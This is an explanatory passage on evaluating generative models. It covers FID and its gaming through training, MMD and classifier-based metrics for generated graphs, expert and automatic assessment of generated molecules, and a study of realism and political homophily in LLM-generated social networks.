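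They also measured how far each altered image's embedding lay from those of real photographs of the same weather. Some of the models' verdicts contradicted this distance. One editing program turned day into night by making the scene almost black. All three models rejected these pictures, although their distances were only 92 to 142. The models accepted night scenes with visible streets and plausible lamps, whose distances were 337 to 406. Real night photographs are mostly dark, so a black picture resembles them statistically even though no driver would see the road that way.

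The researchers examined the most extreme disagreements and agreed with the models' scores. Their reading of those examples is reasonable, but they chose the examples for being extreme, and no independent people rated the images. They cite a survey of image editing in which scores from such models correlated with human ratings at about 0.72 to 0.94, and they warn that this may not carry over to weather.

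Comparing the altered images with real ones is also difficult. The models accepted 92.5% of the snow scenes from the two best programs and 91.7% of real snow photographs, but these similar rates may not mean that the programs matched reality. The models judged each real photograph on its own and only had to decide whether the weather looked convincing. Real snowfall can also be light, so a program that always adds heavy snow may get more approvals than real photographs do.

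A better check compares the metric, the model judges and people on the same images. Abdal, Burgess and colleagues (2026) did this in *Visual Personalization Turing Test*, but they tested whether an image looks like something a particular person would create or share. They report strong correlations between all three and then used their metric for about 120,000 evaluations. The metric uses only the text prompt behind an image, so it can't detect a badly drawn hand. Its agreement with people is therefore about how well the content fits a person, and it can't be used to judge whether a photograph looks real.

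### Training a generator to improve its score

A metric that ranks existing generators well can stop matching human ratings once developers train a generator to score well on it. Suppose people notice errors in both shape and texture, but the metric detects only errors in shape. Among generators not trained on the metric, those with better shapes usually have better textures too, so its rankings match people's. A generator trained on the metric can improve its score by correcting shapes while its textures get worse.

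A sixth generator, F, could be added to the five in the example, after its developers had trained it to lower its FID. If F had the best FID but people ranked it last, the correlation would fall from 0.8 to 0.03, although the metric and the other five generators hadn't changed. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable when people start to treat it as a target.

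Until recently, FID was hard to use for training because it needs tens of thousands of images, while a training step can handle only about a thousand. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) solved this by keeping running averages of the mean and covariance over many earlier images and adjusting the generator only through the newest ones. When they calculated the distance from the newest images alone, training worsened the FID from 3.31 to 3.84.

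They trained the same generator on several embeddings. To compare the results, they divided the generator's Fréchet distance in each of six embeddings by the distance for real photographs outside the training set, then averaged the six ratios. A ratio of 1 means the generated images are as close to the training photographs as other real photographs are.

| Images | FID | Average ratio over six embeddings |
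|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 |
| Generator before this training | 3.31 | 13.70 |
| Trained on Inception | 0.81 | 10.81 |
| Trained on SigLIP, which matches pictures with captions | 7.71 | 5.85 |
| Trained on Inception, SigLIP and MAE | 0.94 | 4.20 |
| Pushed to extremes on Inception-based scores | 2.09 | 50.66 |

The generator trained on Inception had a better FID than real photographs. Yang and colleagues found its images better than before but not the best of the group. Generators trained on newer embeddings produced better-formed objects, even when their FID was much worse. The last row comes from a stress test with a learning rate 100 times higher than usual. Its images had obvious flaws and unnatural colours, but its FID was still better than the original generator's.

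Seventeen people then compared grids of nine images and cast 2,929 votes. In all three families of generators, they preferred the versions trained on the three embeddings to the originals, so training on a Fréchet distance can produce real improvements. But they still preferred real photographs to the best generator, even though its FID of 0.77 was less than half that of the photographs. They did not vote on the generators trained on Inception alone, so the evidence that those look worse comes from the researchers' own inspection and other metrics.

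*AdvFD* shows that FID can improve while images get visibly worse. The researchers left a generator unchanged and added the same noise pattern to all of its images, adjusting the pattern only to lower the FID. The noise was clearly visible, but the FID improved from 3.31 to 2.56. In a separate training run on the Inception embedding, the Fréchet distance in that embedding fell by 29.4% over 25,000 steps, while the distance calculated with CLIP rose by 8.5%.

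Their remedy is to add an embedding that changes during training. Training adjusts the generator to reduce the distance and the embedding to enlarge the remaining differences, much as a GAN trains two networks against each other. For one generator, this lowered the average ratio over three embeddings not used in training from 8.45 to 6.03. These embeddings are a better test than the training score, but they may miss the same flaws as the embeddings used in training, and the researchers did not ask people to rate the images.

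Training an image generator to reduce a Fréchet distance can also make its images more useful as training data. In *Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss*, Marshall, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated liver and brain scans to train programs that outline tumours. They scored the outlines on real scans by their overlap with the correct ones, where 100 is a perfect match. On one set of liver scans, the score was 46.9 without the extra training on Fréchet distance. It was 52.3 when they measured the distance in an embedding from a network trained on abdominal scans, and 44.5 with the Inception embedding.

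The gain may be somewhat smaller in practice, because the researchers appear to have chosen the best embedding for each dataset using the same test results they report. The gain also wasn't universal. For one type of brain tumour tissue, the new scans raised the score from 65.0 to 66.9, but rotating, flipping and distorting the real scans gave 68.2.

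## Measuring the realism of generated graphs

Researchers can check image metrics against people's ratings, but they rarely have ratings for generated graphs. They check graph metrics in other ways, such as deliberately damaging real graphs and seeing how the score changes. The graphs they work with include molecules, proteins, social networks and artificial patterns that follow a known rule.

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. A computer can store it as an adjacency matrix, a table with one row and one column per node and a 1 wherever an edge joins the two. The nodes must be numbered to write the table, and their order is arbitrary, so two tables can differ in almost every entry and still describe the same graph. A ring of six nodes can be numbered in 720 ways, which give 60 different tables. For 64 nodes, the number of possible orders has 90 digits.

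The edit distance between two graphs is the fewest changes that turn one into the other, and it doesn't depend on how the nodes are numbered. Turning a ring of six nodes into two separate triangles takes four changes, since two edges must be removed and two added. The distance is slow to compute for large graphs because the computer has to find the best way to match the nodes of one graph with those of the other.

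Drawings help little in judging realism because the same ring can appear as a neat hexagon or a tangle of crossing lines, depending on the layout program. Realism is even harder to judge for graphs that change over time, such as a record of contacts in a social network. Hosseini, Simini and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quality Measures for Dynamic Graph Generative Models* that many metrics for these graphs cut the record into snapshots and treat them as unrelated, which loses the order of events.

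### Turning a graph into numbers

Researchers therefore compare descriptors, which come out the same however the nodes are numbered. Five kinds are common.

The degree of a node is its number of edges. A degree histogram gives the share of nodes with each degree, so graphs of different sizes can be compared.

The clustering coefficient of a node with d neighbours is the number of edges among those neighbours, divided by the largest possible number, d(d − 1)/2. In a friendship network, it is 1 if all of a person's friends know each other and 0 if none do.

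The Laplacian spectrum is the list of eigenvalues of the matrix L = I − D^(−½) A D^(−½), where A is the adjacency matrix, D is the diagonal matrix of node degrees and I is the identity matrix. The eigenvalues summarise how the whole graph is connected. They always lie between 0 and 2, and the number of zeros equals the number of connected components.

Orbit counts record how often each node occupies each position in every small connected pattern, such as the end or middle of a four-node path. Most researchers use patterns of four nodes, and some also use five.

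A graph neural network calculates its own descriptor of a graph. Each node starts with some numbers, such as its degree. In every round, the program combines each node's numbers with those of its neighbours and passes the result through a small neural network shared by all nodes. After a few rounds, it pools the numbers from all the nodes into one list, which is the descriptor.

The ring of six and the two triangles show how much the choice matters.

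| Descriptor | Ring of six nodes | Two separate triangles |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees | 2 for every node | 2 for every node |
| Clustering coefficients | 0 for every node | 1 for every node |
| Laplacian spectrum | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5, 2 | 0, 0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 |
| Connected patterns of four nodes | 6 paths | None |
| Graph neural network that starts from degrees | Same result as for the triangles | Same result as for the ring |

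Every node in both graphs has degree 2, although one graph is connected and the other isn't. The neural network can't distinguish the graphs either, because every node starts with a 2 and receives a 2 from each of its two neighbours, so all twelve nodes go through the same calculation in every round.

The spectrum distinguishes these two graphs but not some others. A ring of four nodes and a star with three arms both have the spectrum 0, 1, 1, 2, although the ring has one more edge, but their degrees distinguish them. No descriptor here distinguishes every pair, so researchers usually report several.

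### Maximum mean discrepancy for graphs

The standard procedure is to calculate one descriptor for every real and every generated graph, choose a kernel and compute the MMD between the two sets. Repeating this for each descriptor gives one score for degrees, one for clustering and so on.

Suppose the real process always produces the ring and a generator always produces the two triangles. The MMD on degrees is 0, a perfect score. The MMD on clustering depends on the width of the kernel. With a Gaussian kernel on clustering histograms, MMD² is 2.00 for a width of 0.1, 1.26 for a width of 1 and 0.02 for a width of 10. The graphs are the same in all three cases, but 0.02 would look like an excellent score in a table of results.

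O'Bray and colleagues studied how this freedom affects published comparisons. They found that the developers of three well-known generators, GraphRNN, GRAN and Graph Score Matching, had each used a different kernel. One was very slow to compute, and another, based on the total variation distance between histograms, was not a valid kernel, so the theory behind MMD doesn't cover its results. The developers had also fixed the kernel widths in advance without explaining the choice.

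The researchers then generated graphs with all three programs and compared them with four kinds of artificial graph, using the three kernels and widths from 0.00001 to 100,000. They labelled the programs A, B and C to keep attention on the method. With the right settings, any of the three could come first. On one dataset, changing the kernel while keeping the same width changed which program came first. In another comparison, B was ahead wherever the MMD separated the programs clearly, but at the width the developers had chosen, all the scores were tiny and A came first.

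O'Bray and colleagues recommend also calculating the MMD between the training graphs and the test graphs. Both sets are real, so their MMD is an example of a very good score. Thompson and colleagues similarly split a dataset of real grid graphs in half and compared the halves. Their results also show that descriptors can contradict each other. Of the four generators they compared, a fully trained GraphRNN had the best MMD on clustering and the worst on degrees and orbit counts. Grids contain no triangles, so every clustering coefficient in the real data is 0, and a generator can match that perfectly while getting almost everything else wrong.

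### Damaging real graphs on purpose

Without human ratings, researchers need another way to know which of two sets of graphs is less realistic. In a perturbation test, they damage copies of real graphs by increasing amounts and check whether the metric's score rises with the damage.

O'Bray and colleagues damaged graphs by adding, removing or moving edges, or by attaching new nodes. With the best kernel and width for each case, the MMD usually followed the amount of damage closely. With the worst kernel and width, it was often unrelated to the damage, and the MMD for clustering coefficients sometimes fell as the damage grew, as if the graphs were becoming more realistic. Whatever the kernel, the MMD can't reflect damage that leaves the descriptor unchanged. For example, removing edges from a graph without triangles never changes its clustering coefficients.

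They suggest running such a test before comparing generators and keeping the settings whose scores track the damage most closely. The choice depends only on the real graphs, so a developer can't pick the settings that favour a new generator. But someone still has to decide which kind of damage matters, since a setting that detects extra edges well may detect missing ones poorly.

Thompson and colleagues tested for diversity as well as fidelity. In the fidelity tests, they replaced real graphs with random ones of the same size and density, or rewired a growing share of the edges. In the diversity tests, they grouped similar real graphs. They then either replaced the graphs in a group with copies of its most central member, or deleted whole groups and replaced them with duplicates of graphs from the remaining groups. Both changes reduced the set's variety while keeping every graph in it real.

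The table gives the average rank correlation between each score and the amount of damage, where 1 is ideal. The last three scores use an untrained graph neural network with random weights.

| Metric | Fidelity tests | Diversity tests |
|---|---|---|
| MMD on degrees | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| MMD on clustering | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| MMD on orbit counts | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Fréchet distance, untrained network | 0.98 | 0.44 |
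| Precision and recall combined, untrained network | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| MMD with a Gaussian kernel, untrained network | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The older scores on degrees and clustering detected broken graphs almost perfectly but often missed a loss of variety, such as when a generator keeps producing the same few good graphs. The Fréchet distance had the same weakness even with the new descriptor, so the network alone doesn't explain the improvement. Thompson and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric matters more than the choice of network. They recommend the Gaussian MMD for at least 42 graphs and the combination of precision and recall for fewer.

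The untrained network is useful because graphs have no equivalent of Inception-v3. A network trained on molecules, whose nodes carry atom types, can't process a social network. Training a separate network for each dataset brought almost no benefit. The average correlation over all the network-based metrics was 0.72 with trained networks and 0.71 with untrained ones. The new scores were also much faster to compute. The Gaussian MMD took two minutes on large sets, while some older scores took up to 30 hours.

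Hosseini and colleagues suggest that the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma may explain why random weights work. According to this theorem, projecting data at random into fewer dimensions roughly preserves the distances between the points, so items that differ usually stay apart. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has proved a version of the theorem for graph neural networks. The explanation also has limits, because the network gives the ring and the triangles the same descriptor whatever its weights are.

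Perturbation tests also use damage that is easy to produce, such as random rewiring, while a generator's mistakes may follow a pattern. Romano, Grassia and Mangioni (2025), in *Beyond MMD*, tested generators' output instead. They trained a graph neural network to sort graphs into ten kinds, five of them real, including infrastructure networks and connectomes (maps of connections in a brain). This classifier correctly labelled 89% of real infrastructure networks and 92% of real connectomes. They then trained the generator GRAN on each real kind separately and ran the classifier on its output.

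The network classified only 3% of GRAN's infrastructure graphs as infrastructure, although four of the five MMDs for them were below 0.03. It labelled 97% of the generated connectomes as biological networks and none as connectomes. The MMD on the spectrum was 0.75 for the connectomes, so a reader who looked at every score would have noticed a problem. The network also had to assign each graph to one of ten kinds, so it may label graphs "biological" when they resemble none of them. Its labels are good evidence that something is wrong with the graphs but little evidence of what.

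### Forty test graphs

Many comparisons of graph generators use very few graphs. The most common artificial datasets have 128 training graphs and 40 test graphs, and *Flowette* (2026) follows earlier work in generating 40 graphs to match the test set. Krimmel and colleagues measured how much such small samples distort the MMD by drawing samples of 8 to 4,096 graphs from a large pool, 100 times for each size. At 20 to 40 graphs, most of the score came from a systematic error that shrinks as the sample grows.

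The usual formula overestimates MMD² because it compares every graph with itself. A graph's similarity to itself is 1, higher than its similarity to any different graph, so the average similarity within each set is too high. If different graphs have an average similarity of s, the excess is (1 − s)/n for a set of n graphs. With s = 0.9 and 40 graphs in each set, a perfect generator would get an MMD² of about 0.005 instead of 0. With 4,096 graphs in each set, it would get about 0.00005.

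Leaving out the self-comparisons removes the error, but Krimmel and colleagues found that the scores then varied so much from sample to sample that comparisons at this size were still unreliable. They recommend using larger sets and reporting how much the score varies. To provide larger sets, they built Planar-L, SBM-L and Lobster-L, each with 4,096 test graphs. Planar-L contains planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges. SBM-L graphs have two to five communities, with many edges inside them and few between them. Lobster-L graphs are trees in which every node is at most two steps from a central path.

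Developers still publish results on the small sets. *Vasicek Graph Diffusion Model* (2026) reports an MMD on degrees of 0.0003 for its generator on the Planar set, against 0.0007 for an earlier generator, GruM. The difference held in all six pairs of runs with matched random seeds, which gives a p-value of 0.03125, the lowest this test can produce with six pairs. New seeds change the generated graphs but not the test set, so the result could still be different with 40 other planar graphs.

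*PolarFlow* (2026) describes an average MMD ratio as part of the standard protocol. For each descriptor, researchers divide the MMD between generated and test graphs by the MMD between training and test graphs, then average the results. A ratio of 1 should mean that the generated graphs are as good as real data. Krimmel and colleagues object that the two MMDs often come from samples of different sizes. By the formula above, 40 graphs from a perfect generator would get a ratio of about 1.5 on the Planar set, because the sampling error is smaller for the 128 training graphs.

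Averaging also gives the most weight to whichever descriptor has the smallest denominator. *Beyond Flat Walks* (Bian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists published results for a set of protein graphs, including an average ratio of 287.9 for a generator called GEEL. GEEL's MMD is largest on clustering, at 0.38, but clustering contributes a ratio of only about 55. Degrees contribute a ratio of about 700, because the real training and test graphs differ by just 0.0003 on that descriptor.

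### Valid, unique and novel graphs

Some kinds of graphs have to obey a rule, so a program can check each one separately. For example, it can test whether a graph is planar or a lobster tree, or whether the atoms in a molecule have a possible number of bonds. Validity is the share of generated graphs that obey the rule. Uniqueness is the share that aren't duplicates of each other, and novelty is the share that don't appear in the training data. Researchers often combine the three into V.U.N., the share of graphs that are valid, unique and novel at once.

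Validity, uniqueness and novelty are measured together because each is easy to satisfy alone. A generator that returns its training graphs has perfect validity but no novelty. One version of Bian and colleagues' generator produced valid community graphs 92.6% of the time, but only about 41% were unique and about 41% were novel. Its V.U.N. was 27.6%, compared with 66.9% for an older method.

Beyond checking the rule, V.U.N. doesn't measure how similar the generated graphs are to the real ones. The real graphs in the Planar set have 64 nodes and about 178 edges. A program that produced random trees with 64 nodes and 63 edges would score close to 100%, since every tree is planar and there are so many different trees that repeats would be very rare. None of these trees would look like the real graphs. Many real networks, such as friendships in a school, have no rule to check, so V.U.N. can't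 be used for them.

### PolyGraph Discrepancy

Krimmel and colleagues apply their classifier-based metric to graphs in five steps:

1. Calculate six descriptors for every graph. These are the degree histogram, the clustering histogram, the Laplacian spectrum, the orbit counts for four nodes, the orbit counts for five nodes, and the output of an untrained graph neural network.
2. Split the real graphs and the generated graphs into halves, and put one half of each aside.
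3. For each descriptor, divide the remaining graphs into four parts, train a classifier on three of them and score it on the fourth. Do this four times, so that each part serves once for scoring, and average the results.
4. Choose the descriptor with the highest average, which is the one that best exposes the generator.
5. Train a new classifier with that descriptor on all the graphs from step 3, and score it on the graphs that were put aside.

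The last step needs fresh graphs because the highest of six uncertain scores is likely to be too high by luck. The classifier is TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance to handle tables of data. It needs no tuning, so laboratories that use it should get comparable results.

The score estimates the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Negative estimates count as 0. Krimmel and colleagues multiply the score by 100, so it runs from 0 to 100. Comparing real training graphs with real test graphs gave scores of 0.2 on Planar-L, 0.0 on Lobster-L and 0.4 on SBM-L, so a perfect generator should score close to 0.

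For the generator that makes two triangles instead of a ring, the classifier based on degrees would score 0 and the one based on clustering would score close to 100. The metric would use the clustering score. Averaging over descriptors would obscure the problem by including uninformative ones.

### How well the discrepancy follows known quality

Krimmel and colleagues ran perturbation tests on five datasets. They added, removed and rewired edges, mixed in random graphs, and introduced edge swapping, which exchanges the ends of two edges without changing any node's degree. A single swap can turn two triangles into a ring of six nodes. The MMDs on degrees and on the untrained network's output had difficulty detecting edge swaps, but the discrepancy detected them through other descriptors. Across the tests, the discrepancy tracked the amount of damage about as well as the MMDs did, so these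 tests alone give little reason to replace the MMDs with it.

The second kind of test gives a better reason. The researchers trained six versions of DiGress, a diffusion model for graphs, with between 15 and 90 denoising steps. More steps generally gave better graphs, with the V.U.N. rising from 0% to 51% and the discrepancy falling from 100 to 69. Across the six versions, the discrepancy had a linear correlation of 0.99 with validity, compared with 0.71 to 0.83 for the MMDs.

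They also tracked DiGress during training. The table shows how steadily each score improved, measured as a rank correlation, where 1 means the score improved at every step.

| Dataset | Validity | Discrepancy | MMD on clustering | MMD on degrees | MMD on orbit counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planar-L | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| SBM-L | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Lobster-L | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.68 | −0.13 | −0.07 |

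On Lobster-L, two of the MMDs tended to get slightly worse as training continued, while validity rose. A developer who used them to decide when to stop training could easily have kept a poor version. The MMD on clustering did much better, and on Lobster-L it followed validity as closely as the discrepancy did. All of these figures come from one generator, and interpreting them this way assumes that more training improves it. The rise in validity supports that assumption, but validity is an incomplete standard, since a program that only makes trees could satisfy it.

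### When the two kinds of score disagree

The comparison of four generators on Planar-L contains a direct conflict. AutoGraph writes a graph as a sequence and generates it the way a language model generates text. ESGG builds large graphs by expanding small ones in stages. GRAN adds nodes in blocks. Higher is better for V.U.N., and lower is better in all the other columns.

| Generator | V.U.N. | Discrepancy | Classifier on degrees | Classifier on clustering | Classifier on five-node orbits |
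|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGraph | 85.7 | 34.1 | 8.7 | 10.2 | 34.1 |
| DiGress | 79.6 | 46.7 | 25.4 | 28.3 | 46.7 |
| ESGG | 93.9 | 47.7 | 26.3 | 16.4 | 47.7 |
| GRAN | 3.1 | 99.5 | 98.1 | 99.3 | 99.4 |

ESGG scores better than AutoGraph on V.U.N. (93.9 against 85.7) but worse on the discrepancy (47.7 against 34.1). These results are compatible because ESGG more often produces a new graph that is planar, but its planar graphs differ more from the real ones, which come from scattering 64 points over a square and joining neighbouring points into triangles. AutoGraph was closer to the real graphs on all six descriptors, so its lower discrepancy doesn't depend on which descriptor the metric selected. For generating planar graphs, ESGG is the better choice unless the graphs need to pass for samples of this particular process, in which case AutoGraph is better.

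GRAN's poor scores on planar graphs may come from repetition rather than an inability to make planar graphs. Its V.U.N. of 3.1% is 128 graphs out of 4,096, and its MMDs on degrees, clustering and the spectrum, with self-comparisons left out, were all about 0.0078, which is 1/128. A set of 128 good graphs repeated 32 times each would produce both results. A classifier easily recognises repeats, because copies of the same graph turn up in both the training half and the held-out half, so the discrepancy of 99.5 may measure repetition. The MMDs were much less sensitive to it, and GRAN scored better than DiGress on the degree and clustering MMDs.

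Bian and colleagues found a conflict in the opposite direction for macrocycles, molecules that contain a large ring. One version of their generator had a discrepancy of 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.639 for the older method. But its novelty was only 0.658, compared with 0.999, so about a third of its molecules came from the training data. Copies of real molecules lower a discrepancy just as they lower a Fréchet distance. A second version, which saw the parts of each molecule in a more varied order during training, raised novelty to 0.967 and still had a discrepancy of 0.204. Most of the improvement therefore did not come from copying, and it remained when the researchers scored only the new molecules. Without the novelty figure, the first version would have looked clearly best.

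### Limits of the discrepancy

The discrepancy is only a lower bound, and it misses differences that no descriptor captures. The six general descriptors ignore node and edge labels, so for molecules Krimmel and colleagues replace them with chemical ones. The chemical descriptors require valid molecules, so invalid ones must be discarded first. A generator that produced mostly invalid molecules and a few excellent ones could therefore get a good score, which is another reason to report validity alongside it.

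Using only the most telling descriptor can also miss part of a problem, because two descriptors may each show a different part. When Krimmel and colleagues gave one classifier all the descriptors together, the ranking of the two best generators on Lobster-L reversed. With the single descriptor, DiGress scored 4.0 and AutoGraph 16.6, where lower is better. With the combined descriptors, AutoGraph scored 34.7 and DiGress 47.6. Both versions are lower bounds and the combined one is higher, so the second ranking uses more of the available evidence. The researchers still recommend the single descriptor, because it shows what is wrong with the graphs. A developer who only wants to know which generator is closer to the real data has good reason to calculate both.

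The score also needs several hundred graphs to be stable, with the threshold at about 256. The protein dataset has only 92 test graphs, and AutoGraph's score of 57.3 on it had a standard deviation of 11.5. Krimmel and colleagues did not test the score on graphs whose edges have a direction or that change over time.

None of these validations used human judges. O'Bray and colleagues, Thompson and colleagues, and Krimmel and colleagues compared their metrics with damage they had deliberately done to graphs, with rules that a program could check, or with the length of training. These standards show whether a score moves in the right direction, but not how large a difference must be to matter to people who use the graphs. A discrepancy of 34 on Planar-L means that a classifier can tell many of AutoGraph's graphs from real ones by counting patterns of five nodes. These experiments can't show whether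 a specialist would notice anything, or would object first to some fault that none of the six descriptors measures.

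## How experts judge generated molecules and networks

Trained people can judge a molecule from a drawing, unlike most graphs. Medicinal chemists, who design compounds that might become drugs, look at drawn structures every day and decide which ones a laboratory should make. Researchers can therefore have people judge generated molecules, as they do with images and text.

### A Turing test with chemists

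In *A Turing Test for Molecular Generators* (2020), Bush, Pogany and colleagues at the drug company GSK report three tests inspired by Turing's. Their generators start from a promising compound, called a lead, and propose variations on it. In *BRADSHAW* (2019), Green, Pickett and colleagues describe the main methods GSK was using. One program applies changes from a large collection of recorded "matched pairs", such as replacing one ring of atoms with another or adding a small carbon group. Another cuts the lead at bonds that chemists can readily break and swaps in fragments from the company's own compounds. The third, RG2SMI, is a neural network that reduces the lead to a simplified outline and writes up to 1,000 molecules with the same outline.

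*Validating Automated Design and Active Learning*, a conference talk by Pickett, Green and colleagues, compares compounds from automated design programs with those that experienced medicinal chemists suggested for the same leads. The chemists also tried to tell the programs' compounds from their colleagues', and they found the generated compounds as valid as other chemists' suggestions. This is a sensible standard, because chemists don't accept everything their colleagues suggest either.

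Bush and colleagues found "profound differences" in how well the generators performed, and the program based on matched pairs did excellently on all three tests. According to *Accelerating discovery of bioactive ligands with pharmacophore-informed generative models* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), RG2SMI had trouble producing designs like the chemists' own and designs that chemists would accept.

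The matched-pair program had an advantage in the Turing test, since it reuses changes already present in the record of known compounds. A program that proposes unfamiliar but useful molecules could do worse, because the test measures whether a molecule looks like a chemist's idea, not whether it works. Xie and colleagues' own generator proposed compounds with an unfamiliar core structure for blocking PLK1, a protein involved in cell division. They made four and tested them in the laboratory. Three worked at low concentrations, and the best was nearly as potent as the known drug they used as a reference.

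### Molecules that pass the scores and fail the chemist

Most developers use automatic scores instead of asking chemists. *GuacaMol* (Brown, Fiscato and colleagues, 2018) provides a standard set. It measures validity, novelty, and how closely the distributions of the generated molecules' physical and chemical properties match those of real molecules. Another score uses the Fréchet ChemNet Distance, which applies the formula behind FID to embeddings from ChemNet, a network trained to predict molecules' biological activity. GuacaMol converts this distance into a score of exp(−0.2 × distance), so a perfect score is 1.

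| Source of the molecules | Validity | Novelty | Property score | ChemNet score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real molecules picked at random | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.998 | 0.929 |
| SMILES LSTM, which writes molecules as text | 0.959 | 0.912 | 0.991 | 0.913 |
| Graph MCTS, which searches for molecules as graphs | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.522 | 0.015 |

Every molecule from Graph MCTS was valid and almost all were new, but its ChemNet score corresponds to a distance of about 21 from the real set, compared with 0.4 for a random sample of real molecules. Validity only shows that a molecule obeys the rules of bonding. SMILES LSTM made some invalid molecules, but its valid ones resembled the real set almost as closely as the random sample did.

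A good Fréchet ChemNet Distance doesn't mean a chemist would accept every molecule. Like FID, it scores only whole sets, so a few absurd molecules among thousands hardly affect it. ChemNet also learned to predict biological activity, which doesn't require detecting that a compound would be extremely difficult to make.

Brown and colleagues warn that generators can propose compounds that are unstable, reactive, hard to make or unappealing to chemists. They therefore add a filter based on lists of suspect chemical groups. A molecule that fails the filter is probably unsuitable, but one that passes may be unsuitable too, because the lists are incomplete. Suitability can also depend on the disease. Chemists may tolerate a risk of toxicity in a cancer drug that they would reject in a diabetes drug, so a score based on structure alone cannot always match their judgment.

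Other scores estimate how hard a molecule would be to synthesise. Moro (2026), in *The Chemical Imitation Game*, argues that generators combined with such scores now routinely propose molecules that chemists can make and that are reasonable as drugs. It is still difficult to weigh many considerations together, such as whether the compound will affect only its intended target, whether a company could patent it and whether it suits the wider project. Moro proposes a test in which an independent expert tries to distinguish a model's designs from those of an experienced chemist with the same objective. Moro thinks machines have not yet fully passed, but this is an assessment of the field, since the test is still a proposal.

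Language models are a doubtful substitute for expert chemists. *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* (2025) describes an experiment in which models chose between pairs of compounds that chemists at a drug company had already compared for other researchers. The chemists agreed with each other reasonably well, but the models often matched their choices no better than chance. Newer models may do better, but skill at chemistry questions doesn't guarantee it, since the tested models did well on other chemical tasks. Developers still use people for this step. For example, Ryabchenko's (2025) five-stage filter for valid and unique generated molecules includes an evaluation by medicinal chemists.

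### Predicting what the chemists made next

A drug company's records also show which compounds its chemists chose to make, and in what order. *On the difficulty of validating molecular generative models realistically* (2023) uses such records to test whether a generator given a project's early compounds will produce the later ones.

The researchers first trained the generator, REINVENT, on 1.4 million known compounds. They trained it further on each project's more active early compounds, then rewarded it for molecules that a classifier predicted to be active. Finally, they generated 5,000 molecules per project and counted those identical to a highly active compound from the project's middle or late stage.

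Six of the projects came from Teijin Pharma, whose database records when chemists finished making each compound. The other five used public data, which lack such dates, so the researchers put the compounds in an artificial order, starting with the least active and moving towards more active and less similar ones.

| Projects | Matches among the 100 top-scored molecules | Among the top 500 | Among all 5,000 |
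|---|---|---|---|
| Public data, artificial order | 1.60% | 0.64% | 0.21% |
| Company data, real dates | 0.00% | 0.03% | 0.04% |

For the company's projects, about two in 5,000 molecules were matches, and all of them came from two of the six projects. Validity was above 95% and novelty above 70% in every run, so neither metric reflected the low match rate. Uniqueness was lower for the company's projects (15% to 51%) than for the public ones (39% to 82%), meaning the generator often repeated molecules. A filter that discouraged repeated core structures raised uniqueness to nearly 100% but didn't improve the match rate.

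The public projects were easier because the researchers had ordered the compounds largely by activity, which REINVENT was also optimising. Chemists in a real project have to improve several properties at once, such as how quickly the body breaks a compound down, and the goals can change. The generated molecules reflect this difference. In the public projects, they were more similar to the most active late compounds (0.40) than to the least active (0.26), on a scale where 1 means two molecules have identical lists of small structural features. In the company's projects, they were less similar to the most active (0.31) than to the least active (0.38).

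A low match rate doesn't prove that the generated molecules are bad. Brown and colleagues cite estimates of between 10²⁴ and 10⁶⁰ possible drug-like molecules, so a generator could propose many good compounds that nobody has made. A second team of chemists, given the same early compounds, would probably also miss most of the later ones. Their match rate would be a useful baseline. The researchers conclude that judging generators against past projects may be impossible.

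A high match rate can also be misleading. An earlier study reached about 10%, but it picked its test compounds at random, so the training data may have included very similar compounds.

### Friendships written by language models

Specialists judge generated friendship networks by checking for regularities known from real ones, since drawings of the networks are little help. In real networks, people are friends with only a small share of the others, and their friends tend to know each other. Short chains of friends connect almost everyone, and a few people have far more friends than most. People also tend to befriend those who resemble them, which sociologists call homophily.

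In *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily* (2024), Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues had language models create friendships among 50 invented Americans, each with a gender, age, race, religion and political party drawn to match the US population. The researchers compared the generated networks with eight real friendship networks from groups such as physicians, students and prisoners.

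When GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the whole network at once, the result had too few friendships and too little clustering. It did much better when it played one person at a time and chose friends from a list. Those networks overlapped with the real ones on density, clustering, connectedness, path length and community structure. When the list also showed existing friendships, some people became much more popular than others, as in real life. These last networks had an average distance of 0.33 from the real ones, where 0 is a perfect match, compared with 0.50 for the best simple mathematical model.

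Chang and colleagues measured political sorting by dividing the share of friendships that cross party lines by the share expected if people ignored party. In a group that is half Democrats and half Republicans, about half of all possible friendships cross party lines, so a ratio of 0.34 means that about 17% of actual friendships do.

| Measure | Networks by GPT-3.5 Turbo, with existing friendships shown | Real networks |
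|---|---|---|
| Cross-party ties, relative to chance | 0.34 | 0.53 (Twitter) |
| Same-party ties, relative to chance | 1.69 | 1.40 (Twitter) |
| Difference between conservatives' and liberals' exposure to conservatives | 0.53 | 0.40 (Twitter), 0.39 (people who discuss politics), 0.24 (family) |

The exaggeration is probably larger than the Twitter figures suggest, because those come from users who follow politicians and may be unusually partisan. Other models sorted people even more strongly. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B created no friendships between members of different parties, which split the network in two.

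To test whether party merely stood in for other characteristics, Chang and colleagues shuffled the characteristics among the 50 people. Sorting by party was still far stronger than sorting by any other characteristic. Adding hobbies and interests didn't reduce the political sorting, because the model chose them to fit each person's party. It listed "social justice" as an interest for 62.5% of Democrats and almost no Republicans. The researchers suspect that the models learned this pattern from polarised online text, but they did not test that explanation.

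### Why the structure can be right and the network wrong

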